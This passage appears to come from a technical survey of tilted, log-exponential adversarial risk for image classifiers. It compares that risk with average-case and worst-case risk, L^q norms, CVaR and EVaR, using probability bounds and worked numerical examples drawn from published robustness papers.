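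Cross-entropy also tends to fall as a network improves, so the risk at a fixed λ can move toward the average during training. Suppose training divides all of A's losses by ten, to 0.01 and 0.5. With λ still at 1, the risk is 0.0163, which is one-tenth of A's old risk at λ = 0.1. This is only 9% above the new mean of 0.0149, whereas the old risk at λ = 1 was 0.947, more than six times the old mean. Keeping the same weighting would require raising λ as the losses shrink.

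### How slowly the worst case can arrive

A's risk approaches the maximum loss fairly quickly because 1% of perturbations have that loss. A typical smooth loss may reach its maximum at a single point, so the speed depends on how much of the ball around the input has a loss almost as high.

Wang, Gao and Xie prove that the entropic risk tends to the maximum over the ball as η goes to zero, but they do not give a rate. The lower bound above gives one if the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss at two perturbations differs by at most L times the distance between them. Let r be uniform on a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions, and let δ* be the worst perturbation in that ball.

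Shrink the whole ball toward δ*, so that each point keeps only a fraction θ of its distance from δ*. The shrunken ball lies inside the original and has θ^d of its volume. Two points of the original ball are at most 2ρ apart, so every point of the shrunken ball is within 2ρθ of δ* and has a loss of at least M − 2Lρθ. Setting t = 2Lρθ gives

p ≥ (t/(2Lρ))^d

Putting this into the lower bound on R_λ gives

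M − R_λ ≤ t + (d/λ) log(2Lρ/t)

The right side is smallest at t = d/λ, provided this is no more than 2Lρ. Then

M − R_λ ≤ (d/λ) [1 + log(2Lρλ/d)]

Apart from the logarithm, the guaranteed gap is proportional to d/λ. The loss can vary by at most 2Lρ across the ball. Suppose 2Lρ = 5 and d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR image. For λ below about 614, the bound only limits the gap to 5, which already follows from the value of 2Lρ. The bound limits the gap to 4.57 at λ = 1,000 and to 1.16 at λ = 10,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 requires λ ≈ 30,000.

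This guarantee holds for every loss with the given Lipschitz constant, and the typical gap may be much smaller. A's gap at λ = 10 is 0.46 in every dimension, because its bad region has a fixed probability of 1%.

However, the slow convergence does not require a strange loss. Consider a linear loss on the box in which each coordinate may change by up to a fixed amount. Suppose the loss is 2.5 at the original image and can range from 0 to 5, with every coordinate contributing equally. Uniform noise on the box is independent across coordinates, so the expectation of the exponential is a product, and

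R_λ = 2.5 + (d/λ) log(sinh(x)/x), where x = 5λ/(2d)

and sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For d = 3,072, the risk is 2.503 at λ = 10, 2.534 at λ = 100, 2.83 at λ = 1,000 and 4.14 at λ = 10,000. The last value leaves a gap of 0.86, not far below the guaranteed 1.16.

The loss reaches 5 only if all 3,072 coordinates move to their limits in the right directions. Under uniform noise, their effects mostly cancel, so the loss has a standard deviation of only 0.026. If just ten coordinates affected the loss and it still ranged from 0 to 5, R_λ would already be 4.61 at λ = 100.

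This example counts against the idea that R_λ is a convenient substitute for the maximum. The worst perturbation of a linear loss is easy to find, since one sufficiently large step in the direction of the gradient's signs reaches the worst corner of the box, but R_λ stays close to the average until λ is in the thousands.

Very large λ also makes optimization harder. Li and colleagues derive the matrix of second derivatives of a tilted loss with respect to the parameters θ. In the notation for perturbations it is

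∇²R_λ = E_{q_λ}[∇²ℓ] + λ Cov_{q_λ}(∇ℓ)

The covariance term measures how much the gradient varies across perturbations. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the largest curvature provably grows in proportion to the tilt λ once λ is large. Gradient descent usually needs a step size inversely proportional to this curvature, so it must take smaller steps as λ grows. Sampled estimates can also become much less reliable at high λ.

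### The worst case depends on the support of r

As λ → ∞, R_λ converges to the maximum loss over the support of r, which is the set of perturbations whose every neighborhood has positive probability. For a discontinuous loss, the limit is the essential supremum. Within the support, the shape of r affects only the speed of convergence. For example, replacing r with a distribution whose density is everywhere at least half that of r lowers R_λ by at most log(2)/λ.

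The choice of support matters much more. With a uniform distribution on a small ball, R_λ tends to the largest loss in that ball as λ grows, which is the loss that adversarial training usually targets. Zhang and colleagues use a Gaussian limited only by the range of pixel values, so its support is the cube [0, 1]^d of all possible images. As λ grows with this Gaussian fixed, R_λ tends to the largest loss anywhere in the cube.

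That limit gives little information about small perturbations. The cube around a photograph of a cat contains every photograph of a dog at the same resolution. A good classifier should call such an image a dog, but the loss still uses the label "cat", so minimizing this worst case would penalize the classifier for a correct answer.

The problem may appear only at high λ, because the Gaussian makes distant images extremely improbable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8/255 in each coordinate, an image at Euclidean distance 10 from the original has a density lower by a factor of about exp(50,800). If its loss is higher by 5, tilting multiplies its relative density by exp(5λ), which offsets that factor at λ ≈ 10,000. But q_λ can drift outward at much lower λ. For a linear loss with slope vector a and Gaussian noise of variance σ², tilting moves the center of the distribution by λσ²a,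 until the sides of the cube limit the shift.

One remedy is to make the Gaussian narrower as λ increases. In the energy that Zhang and colleagues use, c₁ sets the width of the Gaussian and c₂ is the tilt. If both constants grow while their ratio stays fixed, the risk tends to

max { ℓ(δ) − (c₁/c₂)‖δ‖² }

over all perturbations that keep the image in the cube. The adversary in this limit can go anywhere but pays for distance. That is much closer to the original purpose than the unrestricted maximum, though it still isn't the same as a strict limit on perturbation size.

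### Small balls and three kinds of penalty

The same change from average to worst case has a simple form when the ball is small. Wang, Gao and Xie examine what R_λ adds to the loss at the unperturbed input as the radius ρ and the temperature η both go to zero. They assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input does not change too abruptly.

Let g be this gradient at the unperturbed input, and write each perturbation as ρb, where b is uniform on the unit ball. To first order, the loss at ρb is ℓ(0) + ρg·b. Substituting this into the definition gives

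R_λ ≈ ℓ(0) + η log E_b[exp((ρ/η) g·b)]

The ratio ρ/η, or λρ, now acts as the tilt. Wang, Gao and Xie distinguish three cases, which have the following penalties for KL divergence.

| Behavior of ρ/η | Penalty added to ℓ(0) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to infinity | ρ‖g‖_* | Largest first-order increase in the ball |
| Tends to a constant C | (ρ/C) log E_b[exp(C g·b)] | Soft maximum of the first-order changes |
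| Goes to zero | (ρ²/(2η)) Var_b(g·b) | Variance of the first-order changes |

Here ‖g‖_* is the dual norm, the largest value of g·b over b in the unit ball. It equals the ordinary length of g when the ball is Euclidean and the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates when the ball is a box.

When ρ/η is large, the temperature is so low that R_λ gives the same gradient-norm penalty as worst-case training. When ρ/η is small, the adversary's perturbations are close to uniform noise, and the penalty comes from the same variance expansion as before. The average of g·b is zero because the ball is symmetric, so the ordinary average loss has no first-order penalty. In the middle case, the penalty tends to the variance form as C goes to zero and to the gradient norm as C goes to infinity.

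The variance penalty grows with the square of the slope, like the fixed-tilt penalty under Gaussian noise. But on a ball the penalty cannot keep growing quadratically, because no perturbation in the ball can raise a linear loss by more than ρ‖g‖_*.

The theorem for the variance case bounds the error by a quantity that vanishes faster than ρ. When ρ/η goes to zero, the variance penalty also vanishes faster than ρ, so the theorem as stated would remain true if the penalty were replaced by zero. The proof gives a sharper result, bounding the first-order approximation error by a constant times ρ². The variance penalty is of order ρ²/η, which is larger than this error when η is small. But if η stays fixed while ρ shrinks, the curvature of the loss contributes a term of the same order as the variance penalty, and the formula in the table is incomplete.

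Dimension again affects where the change between penalties occurs. For a Euclidean ball, the variance of g·b is ‖g‖²/(d + 2), so the variance penalty divided by the gradient-norm penalty is

ρ‖g‖ / (2η(d + 2))

The two are comparable only when λρ‖g‖ is about as large as d. In high dimensions, a ratio ρ/η near 1 can give a risk very close to the average rather than a compromise between the average and the worst case.

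In their image-classification experiments, Wang, Gao and Xie set ρ = 0.45 and η = 2ρ = 0.9, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.1. They kept ρ/η constant because this gives the intermediate penalty. One of their datasets is MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. If the ball is Euclidean and the gradient has length 10, the first-order formula gives a penalty of about 0.014, compared with 4.5 for the gradient-norm penalty. A radius of 0.45 may be too large for the first-order formula to be accurate, but this estimate puts the setting much nearer to the variance penalty than to the worst case.

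## How it differs from average adversarial risk

A low average loss and a low R_λ both limit how often a random perturbation can produce a high loss, but the limits can differ by many orders of magnitude. Which limit is tighter depends on which losses count as high, the tilt λ and how widely the losses are spread.

### Bounds on the probability of a high loss

Suppose the loss is never negative. Perturbations with a loss of at least a then contribute at least a × P(ℓ ≥ a) to the mean, where P is the probability under r. Dividing by a gives Markov's inequality:

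P(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ E_r[ℓ] / a

The same argument works for exp(λℓ). Whenever the loss is at least a, exp(λℓ) is at least exp(λa), so

P(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ E_r[exp(λℓ)] / exp(λa) = exp(−λ(a − R_λ))

This is the Chernoff bound, and it also holds for losses that can be negative.

Classifier A has a loss of 5 on 1% of perturbations, so P(ℓ ≥ 5) is 0.010. Its mean loss of 0.149 gives a Markov bound of 0.030. The exponential bound is 0.017 at λ = 1 and 0.010 at λ = 10.

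The exponential bound is loose when λ is small. For A, it equals 0.01 + 0.99 exp(−4.9λ). This is 0.095 at λ = 0.5 and falls below Markov's bound of 0.030 only when λ exceeds about 0.8. As λ goes to zero, the bound tends to 1 and rules out nothing, even though R_λ tends to the mean.

The advantage of a larger λ grows as failures become rarer. For any probability α, Markov's inequality implies that the loss reaches the threshold E_r[ℓ]/α with probability at most α. The exponential bound gives the same guarantee for the threshold R_λ + (1/λ) log(1/α). When α is one in a million, the threshold for A is 149,000 using the average, 14.8 using R_λ at λ = 1, and 5.9 using R_λ at λ = 10. A's loss never exceeds 5, so only the last threshold is close to the losses A can have.

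However, a threshold of 5 favors the exponential bound, because 5 is A's maximum loss. For a threshold between the mean and the maximum, the best λ is the one at which the expected loss under q_λ equals a. This follows from setting the derivative of K(λ) − λa to zero. At that λ the bound becomes

P(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−KL(q_λ‖r))

For A, λ = 1 is the best choice when a = 2.921. The divergence is 1.974, so the exponential bound is 0.139. Markov's inequality, which uses the average loss, gives 0.051, and the true probability is still 0.010. The average gives the tighter bound here because the exponential overweights losses above the threshold. A perturbation with loss 5 counts for 8 times its probability in the exponential bound, but only 1.7 times in Markov's.

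The exponential bound works best when the losses cluster tightly around their mean. For example, the earlier linear loss on a CIFAR-sized image ranges from 0 to 5 with a mean of 2.5. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a loss of 3 or more by 0.83. With λ ≈ 737, R_λ is about 2.75 and the exponential bound is below 10⁻⁸⁰. The bound is this small because R_λ is only 10% above the mean even at such a large λ.

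Li and colleagues note that tail probabilities such as P(ℓ ≥ a) are usually non-smooth and non-convex in the model's parameters, which makes them very hard to minimize globally. The exponential bound can be minimized instead, and it is smooth wherever the loss is.

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) applies the exponential bound to random rotations, shifts and brightness changes. It replaces the loss with Z, the largest change that a transformation of the image causes in any class probability. The predicted label cannot change unless Z reaches half the gap between the two highest class probabilities. If these are 0.82 and 0.10, Z has to reach 0.36.

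Every λ gives a valid bound on the probability of that event, so they compute the bound for 500 values of λ and keep the smallest bound. A sample mean can fall below the true exponential moment, which would make the bound too low, so they repeat the calculation 30 times, take the largest result and divide it by 0.9.

### From one input to a dataset

The exponential bound holds for each input separately, and averaging R_λ over the data weakens it. Suppose that, under every perturbation, 99 inputs have zero loss and one has a loss of 5. The average of R_λ is then 0.05 at every λ. Putting 0.05 into the exponential formula with a = 5 and λ = 10 gives exp(−49.5), but 1% of all perturbed inputs have a loss of 5. Markov's inequality, applied to the mean loss of 0.05, gives a bound of exactly 1%.

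A low dataset average of R_λ limits the probability of a high loss on most inputs individually. If R₁₀ averages 0.05, Markov's inequality applied across inputs shows that R₁₀ is below 1 on at least 95% of them. For each of those inputs, a loss of 5 or more has probability at most exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If instead the average adversarial risk is 0.05, at least 95% of inputs have a mean loss below 1, which guarantees only that a loss of 5 or more has probability below 20% on each. However, an average R₁₀ of 0.05 is a much stronger condition than an average loss of 0.05, and harder to achieve.

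### A proposition in which the average is tightest

In an appendix to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues prove a result that seems to favor the average. Let γ be the smallest loss at which the classifier makes an error (strictly, the infimum). Their Proposition 10 gives a family of lower bounds, one for each λ from 0 to the constant c₂ in their energy:

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − R_λ/γ

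Here R₀ means the average loss. Since R_λ never falls as λ grows, the bound is tightest at λ = 0.

The proof has two steps. Every error has a loss of at least γ, and the other losses are not negative, so

E_r[ℓ] ≥ γ × P(error)

This is the argument behind Markov's inequality, and it gives P(error) ≤ E_r[ℓ]/γ. Jensen's inequality then shows that R_λ is at least E_r[ℓ], so

P(error) ≤ E_r[ℓ]/γ ≤ R_λ/γ

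All the information about errors enters in the first step, which uses only the mean. The second step replaces the mean with a larger number, so it can only loosen the bound. Zhang and colleagues also give the exact amount:

(1/γ) ∫₀^λ KL(q_t‖r)/t² dt

For A at λ = 1 this is (0.947 − 0.149)/5, or 0.16.

The exponential bound falls outside this family because it applies Markov's inequality to exp(λℓ) before taking any logarithm. The table compares the two for classifier A. All of A's errors have loss 5, so γ = 5. A's true probabilistic robustness is 0.990.

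| λ | Proposition 10: 1 − R_λ/γ | Exponential bound: 1 − exp(−λ(γ − R_λ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.990 |

The proposition is correct, but it does not show that the average is more informative about rare failures than R_λ. It compares values of λ within one way of using R_λ that makes no use of the exponential. Zhang and colleagues need the proposition only to show that the objective their training method approximates still bounds probabilistic robustness.

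The average may well be the better choice in their own setting. Their experiments correspond to a tilt of λ ≈ 0.42, where the exponential bounds A's error probability by 0.137 and Proposition 10 bounds it by 0.051, compared with 0.030 from the mean.

The bounds also depend on γ, which must be positive. This always holds for cross-entropy. At an error, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. If this is all we know about A's errors, the average gives an error bound of 0.21, while the exponential bound is 0.82 even at the best λ. Errors that barely cross the decision boundary have modest losses, and the exponential bound is weak when γ is modest.

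The paper describes its main bound in terms of KL divergence, but the bound contains nothing beyond the mean loss. Let p_vic be the density over all images proportional to exp(c₂ℓ), with normalizing constant Z_vic, and let H(r) be the entropy −E_r[log r]. Expanding the divergence gives

log Z_vic − H(r) − KL(r‖p_vic) = c₂ E_r[ℓ]

The left side is the expression in the paper's main theorem. The abstract goes further and calls KL(r‖p_vic) − log Z_vic itself a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which cannot be right in general. A lower bound on a probability cannot exceed 1, but this quantity equals −H(r) − c₂E_r[ℓ], and −H(r) is about 6,300 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. The error does not affect what the method optimizes, because H(r) does not depend on the classifier.

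### The case of 0–1 loss

With the 0–1 loss, an input's average loss is its failure probability p, so there is nothing left to bound. The exponential moment is also simple, since exp(λℓ) is e^λ with probability p and 1 otherwise:

R_λ = (1/λ) log(1 + p(e^λ − 1))

For any fixed λ this rises with p. At a single input, then, R_λ ranks classifiers exactly as the average does, whatever the tilt.

The two risks can rank classifiers differently when they are averaged over more than one input. Suppose one classifier fails on 10% of perturbations at each of two inputs, and another fails on 20% at one input and never at the other. Both have an average failure probability of 0.1. At λ = 5, the log-exponential risk is 0.551 for the first classifier and 0.342 for the second.

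This happens because the logarithm flattens as p grows. At λ = 5, raising an input's failure probability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.551 to its risk, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.132. R_λ is therefore lower when a given number of failures is concentrated on few inputs. If a single logarithm were taken over the perturbations of all inputs, both classifiers would have a risk of 0.551, because only the overall failure rate would matter.

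As λ grows, this preference approaches that of worst-case risk. R_λ stays at 0 when p = 0, but for any positive p it is close to 1 − (1/λ) log(1/p) when λ is large, and it tends to 1. At λ = 50, the two classifiers have risks of 0.954 and 0.484. These risks tend to 1 and 0.5, the shares of inputs at which failure has positive probability.

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) object to this limit. They compare a point where the model's prediction holds on 99% of the surrounding region with one where it holds on only 1%. Worst-case robustness classes both as non-robust, although random noise rarely changes the prediction at the first and nearly always changes it at the second. At λ = 5, R_λ still separates them clearly, with values of 0.18 and 0.998, but at λ = 100 the values are 0.954 and 0.9999.

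The log-exponential risk's preference for concentrated failures can lead to a bad choice. In a variant of the medical example from Wang and colleagues, suppose one network is fully robust for 80% of patients but fails on half of all perturbations for the other 20%, while a second network fails on 5% of perturbations for every patient. The second network makes half as many errors overall, but at λ = 5 its log-exponential risk is 0.425, against 0.173 for the first. The log-exponential risk favors the first network once λ exceeds about 2.1.

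The same preference makes sense if one failure per input is enough to cause harm, as when an attacker gets several random tries at each image. With ten independent perturbations of each input, the chance of at least one failure is 65% at p = 0.1 and 89% at p = 0.2. The classifier with failures at both inputs therefore fails at least once at 65% of inputs on average, compared with 45% for the classifier with failures at only one input.

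### Matching the risk to the threat

The average is the right target when perturbations are random, their distribution is known and the costs of errors add up. Suppose the losses of classifiers A and B are in dollars, and each classifier handles a million images with independent noise. A's expected total is $149,000 and B's is $200,000. The standard deviation of A's total is only about $490, so A will almost certainly be cheaper. Minimizing R_λ at λ = 1 would still select B, because R_λ penalizes A's rare loss of 5 far more than fifty losses of 0.1.

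Wang and colleagues give imperfect sensors in self-driving cars as an example of random perturbations. They argue that ruling out every harmful input in that setting is usually neither feasible nor necessary, as long as the probability of meeting one is low enough.

Some errors are much worse than others, but a known difference in severity can go into the loss itself. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy by 100 for images of the digit 8, as a stand-in for safety-critical objects such as pedestrians. Under Gaussian noise, a network trained without noise had an average loss orders of magnitude higher than a network trained with that noise. No exponential was necessary, because the weight of 100 already accounted for how much worse those errors were.

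Guarantees against random noise can also be weaker than guarantees against an attacker, which can let them cover larger perturbations. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson, 2020) bounds the probability of misclassification under an arbitrary noise distribution. For classifiers of handwritten digits, its method certified a region of uniform noise with nearly 50 times the radius of the best existing method.

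R_λ has a stronger case when the noise is random but r may be wrong. By the variational identity, if the real distribution of perturbations is q, then

E_q[ℓ] ≤ R_λ + (1/λ) KL(q‖r)

Suppose real noise lands in A's bad region 20% of the time instead of 1%, with relative probabilities inside and outside the region unchanged. The divergence is then 0.429, so the guarantee at λ = 1 is a mean loss of at most 1.376. The actual mean loss is 1.080, compared with 0.149 under r. There is no guarantee if q puts any probability on perturbations that have zero probability under r, because the divergence is then infinite.

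In practice, training on the average may be less sensitive to the choice of r than this example suggests. Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, and it also performed decently on uniform noise.

An attacker who searches breaks the link between probability and harm, but how badly depends on the search. Suppose the attacker draws n perturbations from r and uses the worst. The exponential of the largest loss is at most the sum of the n exponentials, and taking expectations and applying Jensen's inequality gives

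E[largest of n losses] ≤ R_λ + (1/λ) log n

The average risk bounds the expected maximum loss over n random tries only by n times the mean. For the linear loss with mean 2.5 and a million tries, this bound is 2.5 million, while the log-exponential risk with λ ≈ 202 gives a bound of 2.64.

An attacker who can compute gradients needs only one step to reach a loss of 5 on the same problem. The exponential bound correctly puts the probability of even a loss of 3 below 10⁻⁸⁰, but that probability applies to random draws from r, which the attacker does not use. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has a related limit, because how easily someone finds a misclassified example depends on the search method as well as on the size of the region. They recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and associate worst-case robustness with security.

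## Other measures between the average and the worst case

Several other measures lie between the mean and the maximum loss over perturbations. The L^q norm raises losses to a power instead of exponentiating them. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the highest losses. Both can rank classifiers differently from R_λ because they weight the same perturbations differently.

### Powers of the loss

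Rice and colleagues measure robustness at one labelled input by

‖ℓ‖_q = (E_r[ℓ^q])^(1/q), with q ≥ 1

and average the result over the data. The loss must not be negative. At q = 1 the norm is the mean loss, and as q grows it tends to the largest loss on the support of r. For classifier A it is 0.51 at q = 2, 3.15 at q = 10 and 4.77 at q = 100. Classifier B's norm is always 0.2, which is lower than A's once q exceeds about 1.27.

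The norm is closely related to the log-exponential risk. Since ℓ^q = exp(q log ℓ),

log ‖ℓ‖_q = (1/q) log E_r[exp(q log ℓ)]

The right side is R_λ with log ℓ in place of ℓ and q in place of λ. Exponentiating both sides gives

‖ℓ‖_q = exp(R_q[log ℓ])

R_λ weights perturbations by the differences between their losses, so 0.1 and 5 compare in the same way as 10.1 and 15. The L^q norm uses ratios instead, because the logarithm turns ratios of losses into differences, so it compares 0.1 and 5 by the factor of 50 between them. Doubling every loss therefore doubles the norm without changing the relative weights, and q needs no adjustment if training shrinks all losses by the same factor. Unlike with R_λ, adding a constant to every loss does change the weights. Adding 1 to both of A's losses raises its L^10 norm from 3.15 to only 3.79, because 6 is about 5.5 times 1.1.

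Ratios may not be the right way to compare cross-entropy losses. A classifier with a loss of 0.0001 gives the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and one with a loss of 0.01 gives it 99%, a difference that hardly matters in most uses. Because the L^q norm compares losses by ratio, it weights these two as unequally as losses of 0.05 and 5, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and under 1%. R_λ at λ = 1 gives losses of 0.0001 and 0.01 nearly equal weight.

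In 2021, Rice and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways. The perturbation r was uniformly distributed over the box that lets each pixel value change by up to 0.03. The table shows the networks' averages over test images.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
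| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

These norms are estimates from path sampling, which draws perturbations from a series of distributions that increasingly favor high losses. The noise-trained network has the lowest norm at q = 1 and q = 10, and the PGD-trained network has the lowest from q = 100 onward. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network already has the lowest norm at q = 10.

Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's norm is far below its loss under PGD. Suppose an image had a maximum loss of 18.1 and an L^1000 norm of 5. If a fraction p of perturbations had the maximum loss, the norm would be at least 18.1 × p^(1/1000), so p could be at most about 10⁻⁵⁵⁹. Fractions this small can occur in 3,072 dimensions, where a box two-thirds as wide as another has only about 10⁻⁵⁴¹ of its volume. The estimated norms may also be too low if the sampler missed the highest losses.

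Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, rescaling and crops, which take only a few parameters to describe. For these, the ordinary network's norm at q = 100 was 4.636, or 82% of the largest loss they found. For pixel changes at the same q, the norm was 15% of the loss under PGD. How close a given q comes to the worst case therefore depends heavily on the dimension of the perturbations, as it does for a given λ.

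They also trained networks to minimize the norm. On MNIST, training on path-sampling estimates at q = 1,000 gave a PGD loss of 1.646, compared with 7.363 for noise training and 0.270 for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this kind of training was difficult because it required so many samples, and they left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

### Averaging only the worst losses

The CVaR at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of perturbations. For classifier A at α = 5%, this fraction consists of the bad region, with 1% of the probability, and another 4% with a loss of 0.1:

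CVaR = (0.01 × 5 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 1.08

At α = 100% the CVaR is the mean, and for α of 1% or less it is A's maximum loss of 5.

CVaR comes from one of the penalized adversaries that Wang, Gao and Xie study. The adversary chooses a distribution q over perturbations and incurs a penalty of η E_r[φ(q/r)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. With φ(x) = x log x − x + 1, the penalty is η times the KL divergence, which leads to R_λ. For CVaR, φ(x) is zero when x is between 0 and 1/α and infinite otherwise. The adversary can then choose any q that makes no perturbation more than 1/α times as likely as it is under r, and η has no effect. To maximize the expected loss, the adversary makes the highest-loss perturbations 1/α times as likely until their probabilities add up to one. These perturbations have total probability α under r, so the expected loss is the mean loss over that fraction.

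A formula that is easier to compute with comes from the dual problem, which for one input is

inf over μ of { μ + E_r[(ηφ)*(ℓ − μ)] }

Here (ηφ)*(s) is the largest value of sx − ηφ(x) over all x. With the φ for CVaR, the largest value is at x = 1/α if s is positive and at x = 0 if s is negative. Therefore

CVaR_α = inf over μ of { μ + (1/α) E_r[max(ℓ − μ, 0)] }

The best μ is the value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. For A at α = 5%, the VaR is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 × 4.9 = 1.08, as before.

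*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) places CVaR and R_λ in one class, the optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

inf over μ of { μ + E_r[g(ℓ − μ)] }

For CVaR, g(s) is max(s, 0)/α, which is zero below the cut-off and rises in a straight line above it. For R_λ, g(s) is (exp(λs) − 1)/λ, which becomes steeper as the loss rises, and the best μ is R_λ itself.

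Wang, Gao and Xie also consider a quadratic penalty, φ(x) = (x² − 1)/2. Its adversary gives no weight to perturbations whose loss ℓ is below a cut-off μ, and weights the rest in proportion to ℓ − μ. If every loss is above the cut-off, the risk is exactly the mean plus Var_r(ℓ)/(2η). For A at η = 1, this is 0.268. As η falls, the cut-off rises, which keeps the risk below the maximum loss. At η = 0.01, A's risk is 4.505, whereas the mean plus Var_r(ℓ)/(2η) would be 12.03.

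They recommend the entropic or the quadratic penalty, and consider the quadratic one more stable at low temperatures, where exponentials can cause numerical errors. Subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating prevents overflow, but the weight can still concentrate on very few perturbations.

### Probabilistically robust learning

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed tolerating errors on a small fraction ρ of perturbations. With the 0–1 loss, an input counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause an error. For other losses, they replace the maximum with the VaR at level ρ. For A, the VaR is 0.1 if ρ is at least 1%, and 5 if ρ is smaller. The criterion therefore doesn't measure how severe a failure is if it is rare enough.

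The tolerance can also reverse R_λ's ranking of concentrated failures above spread-out ones. With the 0–1 loss, R_λ is lower for a classifier that fails on 20% of perturbations at one of two inputs than for one that fails on 10% at both. With ρ = 15%, the first classifier exceeds the tolerance at one input and the second at neither.

Robey and colleagues state that the VaR at ρ = 1/2 equals the average loss if r is symmetric, such as a uniform or Gaussian distribution. This is not true in general, because the VaR at ρ = 1/2 is the median loss, which can differ from the mean even when r is symmetric. With a uniform r, for example, A's median loss is 0.1 and its mean loss is 0.149. CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 100%.

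The VaR is hard to minimize because it can jump, as it does for A at ρ = 1%. Robey and colleagues minimize the CVaR instead, which is the tightest convex upper bound on the VaR. For each image in a training batch, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations and compute their losses.
2. Raise the cut-off μ if more than a fraction ρ of these losses exceed it, and otherwise lower it. Repeat both steps a fixed number of times.
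3. Update the network using the gradients of the losses above μ, and ignore the rest.

On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, they counted the test images on which a network withstood at least 99% of random perturbations. Their method achieved this on 88.55% of images, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training and 82.90% for the best adversarially trained network. The paper describes its lead over the latter as more than six percentage points, but the difference between these figures is 5.65. Accuracy on clean images was 93.82%, close to the 94.38% of ordinary training and well above the 84.38% of PGD training. A network trained on the L^q norm did worse on both measures, withstanding the perturbations on 74.76% of images and classifying 85.07% of clean images correctly.

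A network that withstood 99% of random perturbations had only 0.71% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 1.25% for an ordinarily trained network and 47.07% for a PGD-trained one. Withstanding random perturbations therefore gave essentially no protection against an attacker who uses gradients.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain this for linear classifiers on two classes with Gaussian inputs and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. For any fixed ρ in (0, 1/2], the lowest achievable error under the tolerance criterion exceeds the lowest achievable clean error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the dimension, but for ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink. Robey and colleagues conclude that robustness to nearly all perturbations need not reduce accuracy much in high dimensions. They also prove that for some problems it requires far fewer training examples than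 worst-case robustness.

But the requirement becomes weaker as the dimension grows, because random perturbations rarely move an input far toward a flat boundary. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, the classifier only has to withstand a shift of about 4% of ε in the most harmful direction. Lowering ρ to one in a million raises this to only about 9%, whereas an attacker can move the input the full ε in that direction.

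### Weights in the gradient

Training on any of these measures uses a weighted combination of loss gradients. CVaR multiplies the density by 1/α for perturbations whose loss is above its cut-off and gives no weight to those below it. R_λ weights perturbations in proportion to exp(λℓ). The L^q norm weights them in proportion to ℓ^(q−1), because the gradient of ℓ^q is qℓ^(q−1)∇ℓ.

| Measure | Risk of classifier A | Bad region's share of the gradient weight |
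|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.149 | 1% |
| L² norm | 0.510 | 34% |
| R_λ at λ = 1 | 0.947 | 57.6% |
| CVaR at 5% | 1.080 | 20% |
| L^10 norm | 3.155 | over 99.9% |
| Maximum | 5 | 100% |

CVaR at 5% gives A a higher risk than R₁ does, but it puts much less weight on the bad region. The bad region fills only a fifth of the worst 5%, so the other 80% of the weight goes to perturbations with a loss of 0.1.

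The three methods also respond differently to very high losses. If a perturbation's loss rises from 5 to 6, its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of 2.7 under R₁ and 5.2 under the L^10 norm. If the loss rises from 20 to 21, the factor is still 2.7 under R₁ but only 1.6 under the L^10 norm. Under CVaR, the weight does not change in either case if the loss was already above the cut-off.

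CVaR does not change when losses below the cut-off fall. If A's loss fell from 0.1 to 0 on 90% of perturbations, its CVaR at 5% would remain 1.08, while R₁ would fall from 0.947 to 0.910.

### Choosing λ through a tail fraction

Robey and colleagues object that training a deep network on R_λ gives unstable gradients at large tilts. They also see no clear relationship between the tilt λ and the robustness of the trained classifier, which makes λ hard to choose or interpret. They make the same objection to q.

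The concern about gradients has some theoretical support, and it is strongest near the worst case, because the curvature of a tilted loss can grow with the tilt. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the number of gradient-descent steps, and for large tilts this bound grows roughly in proportion to the tilt. They expect small and moderate tilts to be about as efficient as ordinary training, and their experiments support this.

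The difficulty of interpreting λ has a partial answer in the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). In the notation for perturbations it is

EVaR_α = inf over λ > 0 of { R_λ + (1/λ) log(1/α) }

By the Chernoff bound, the loss reaches the threshold R_λ + (1/λ) log(1/α) with probability at most α, and minimizing over λ gives the lowest such threshold. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives the corresponding threshold for unusually low outcomes in the same way.

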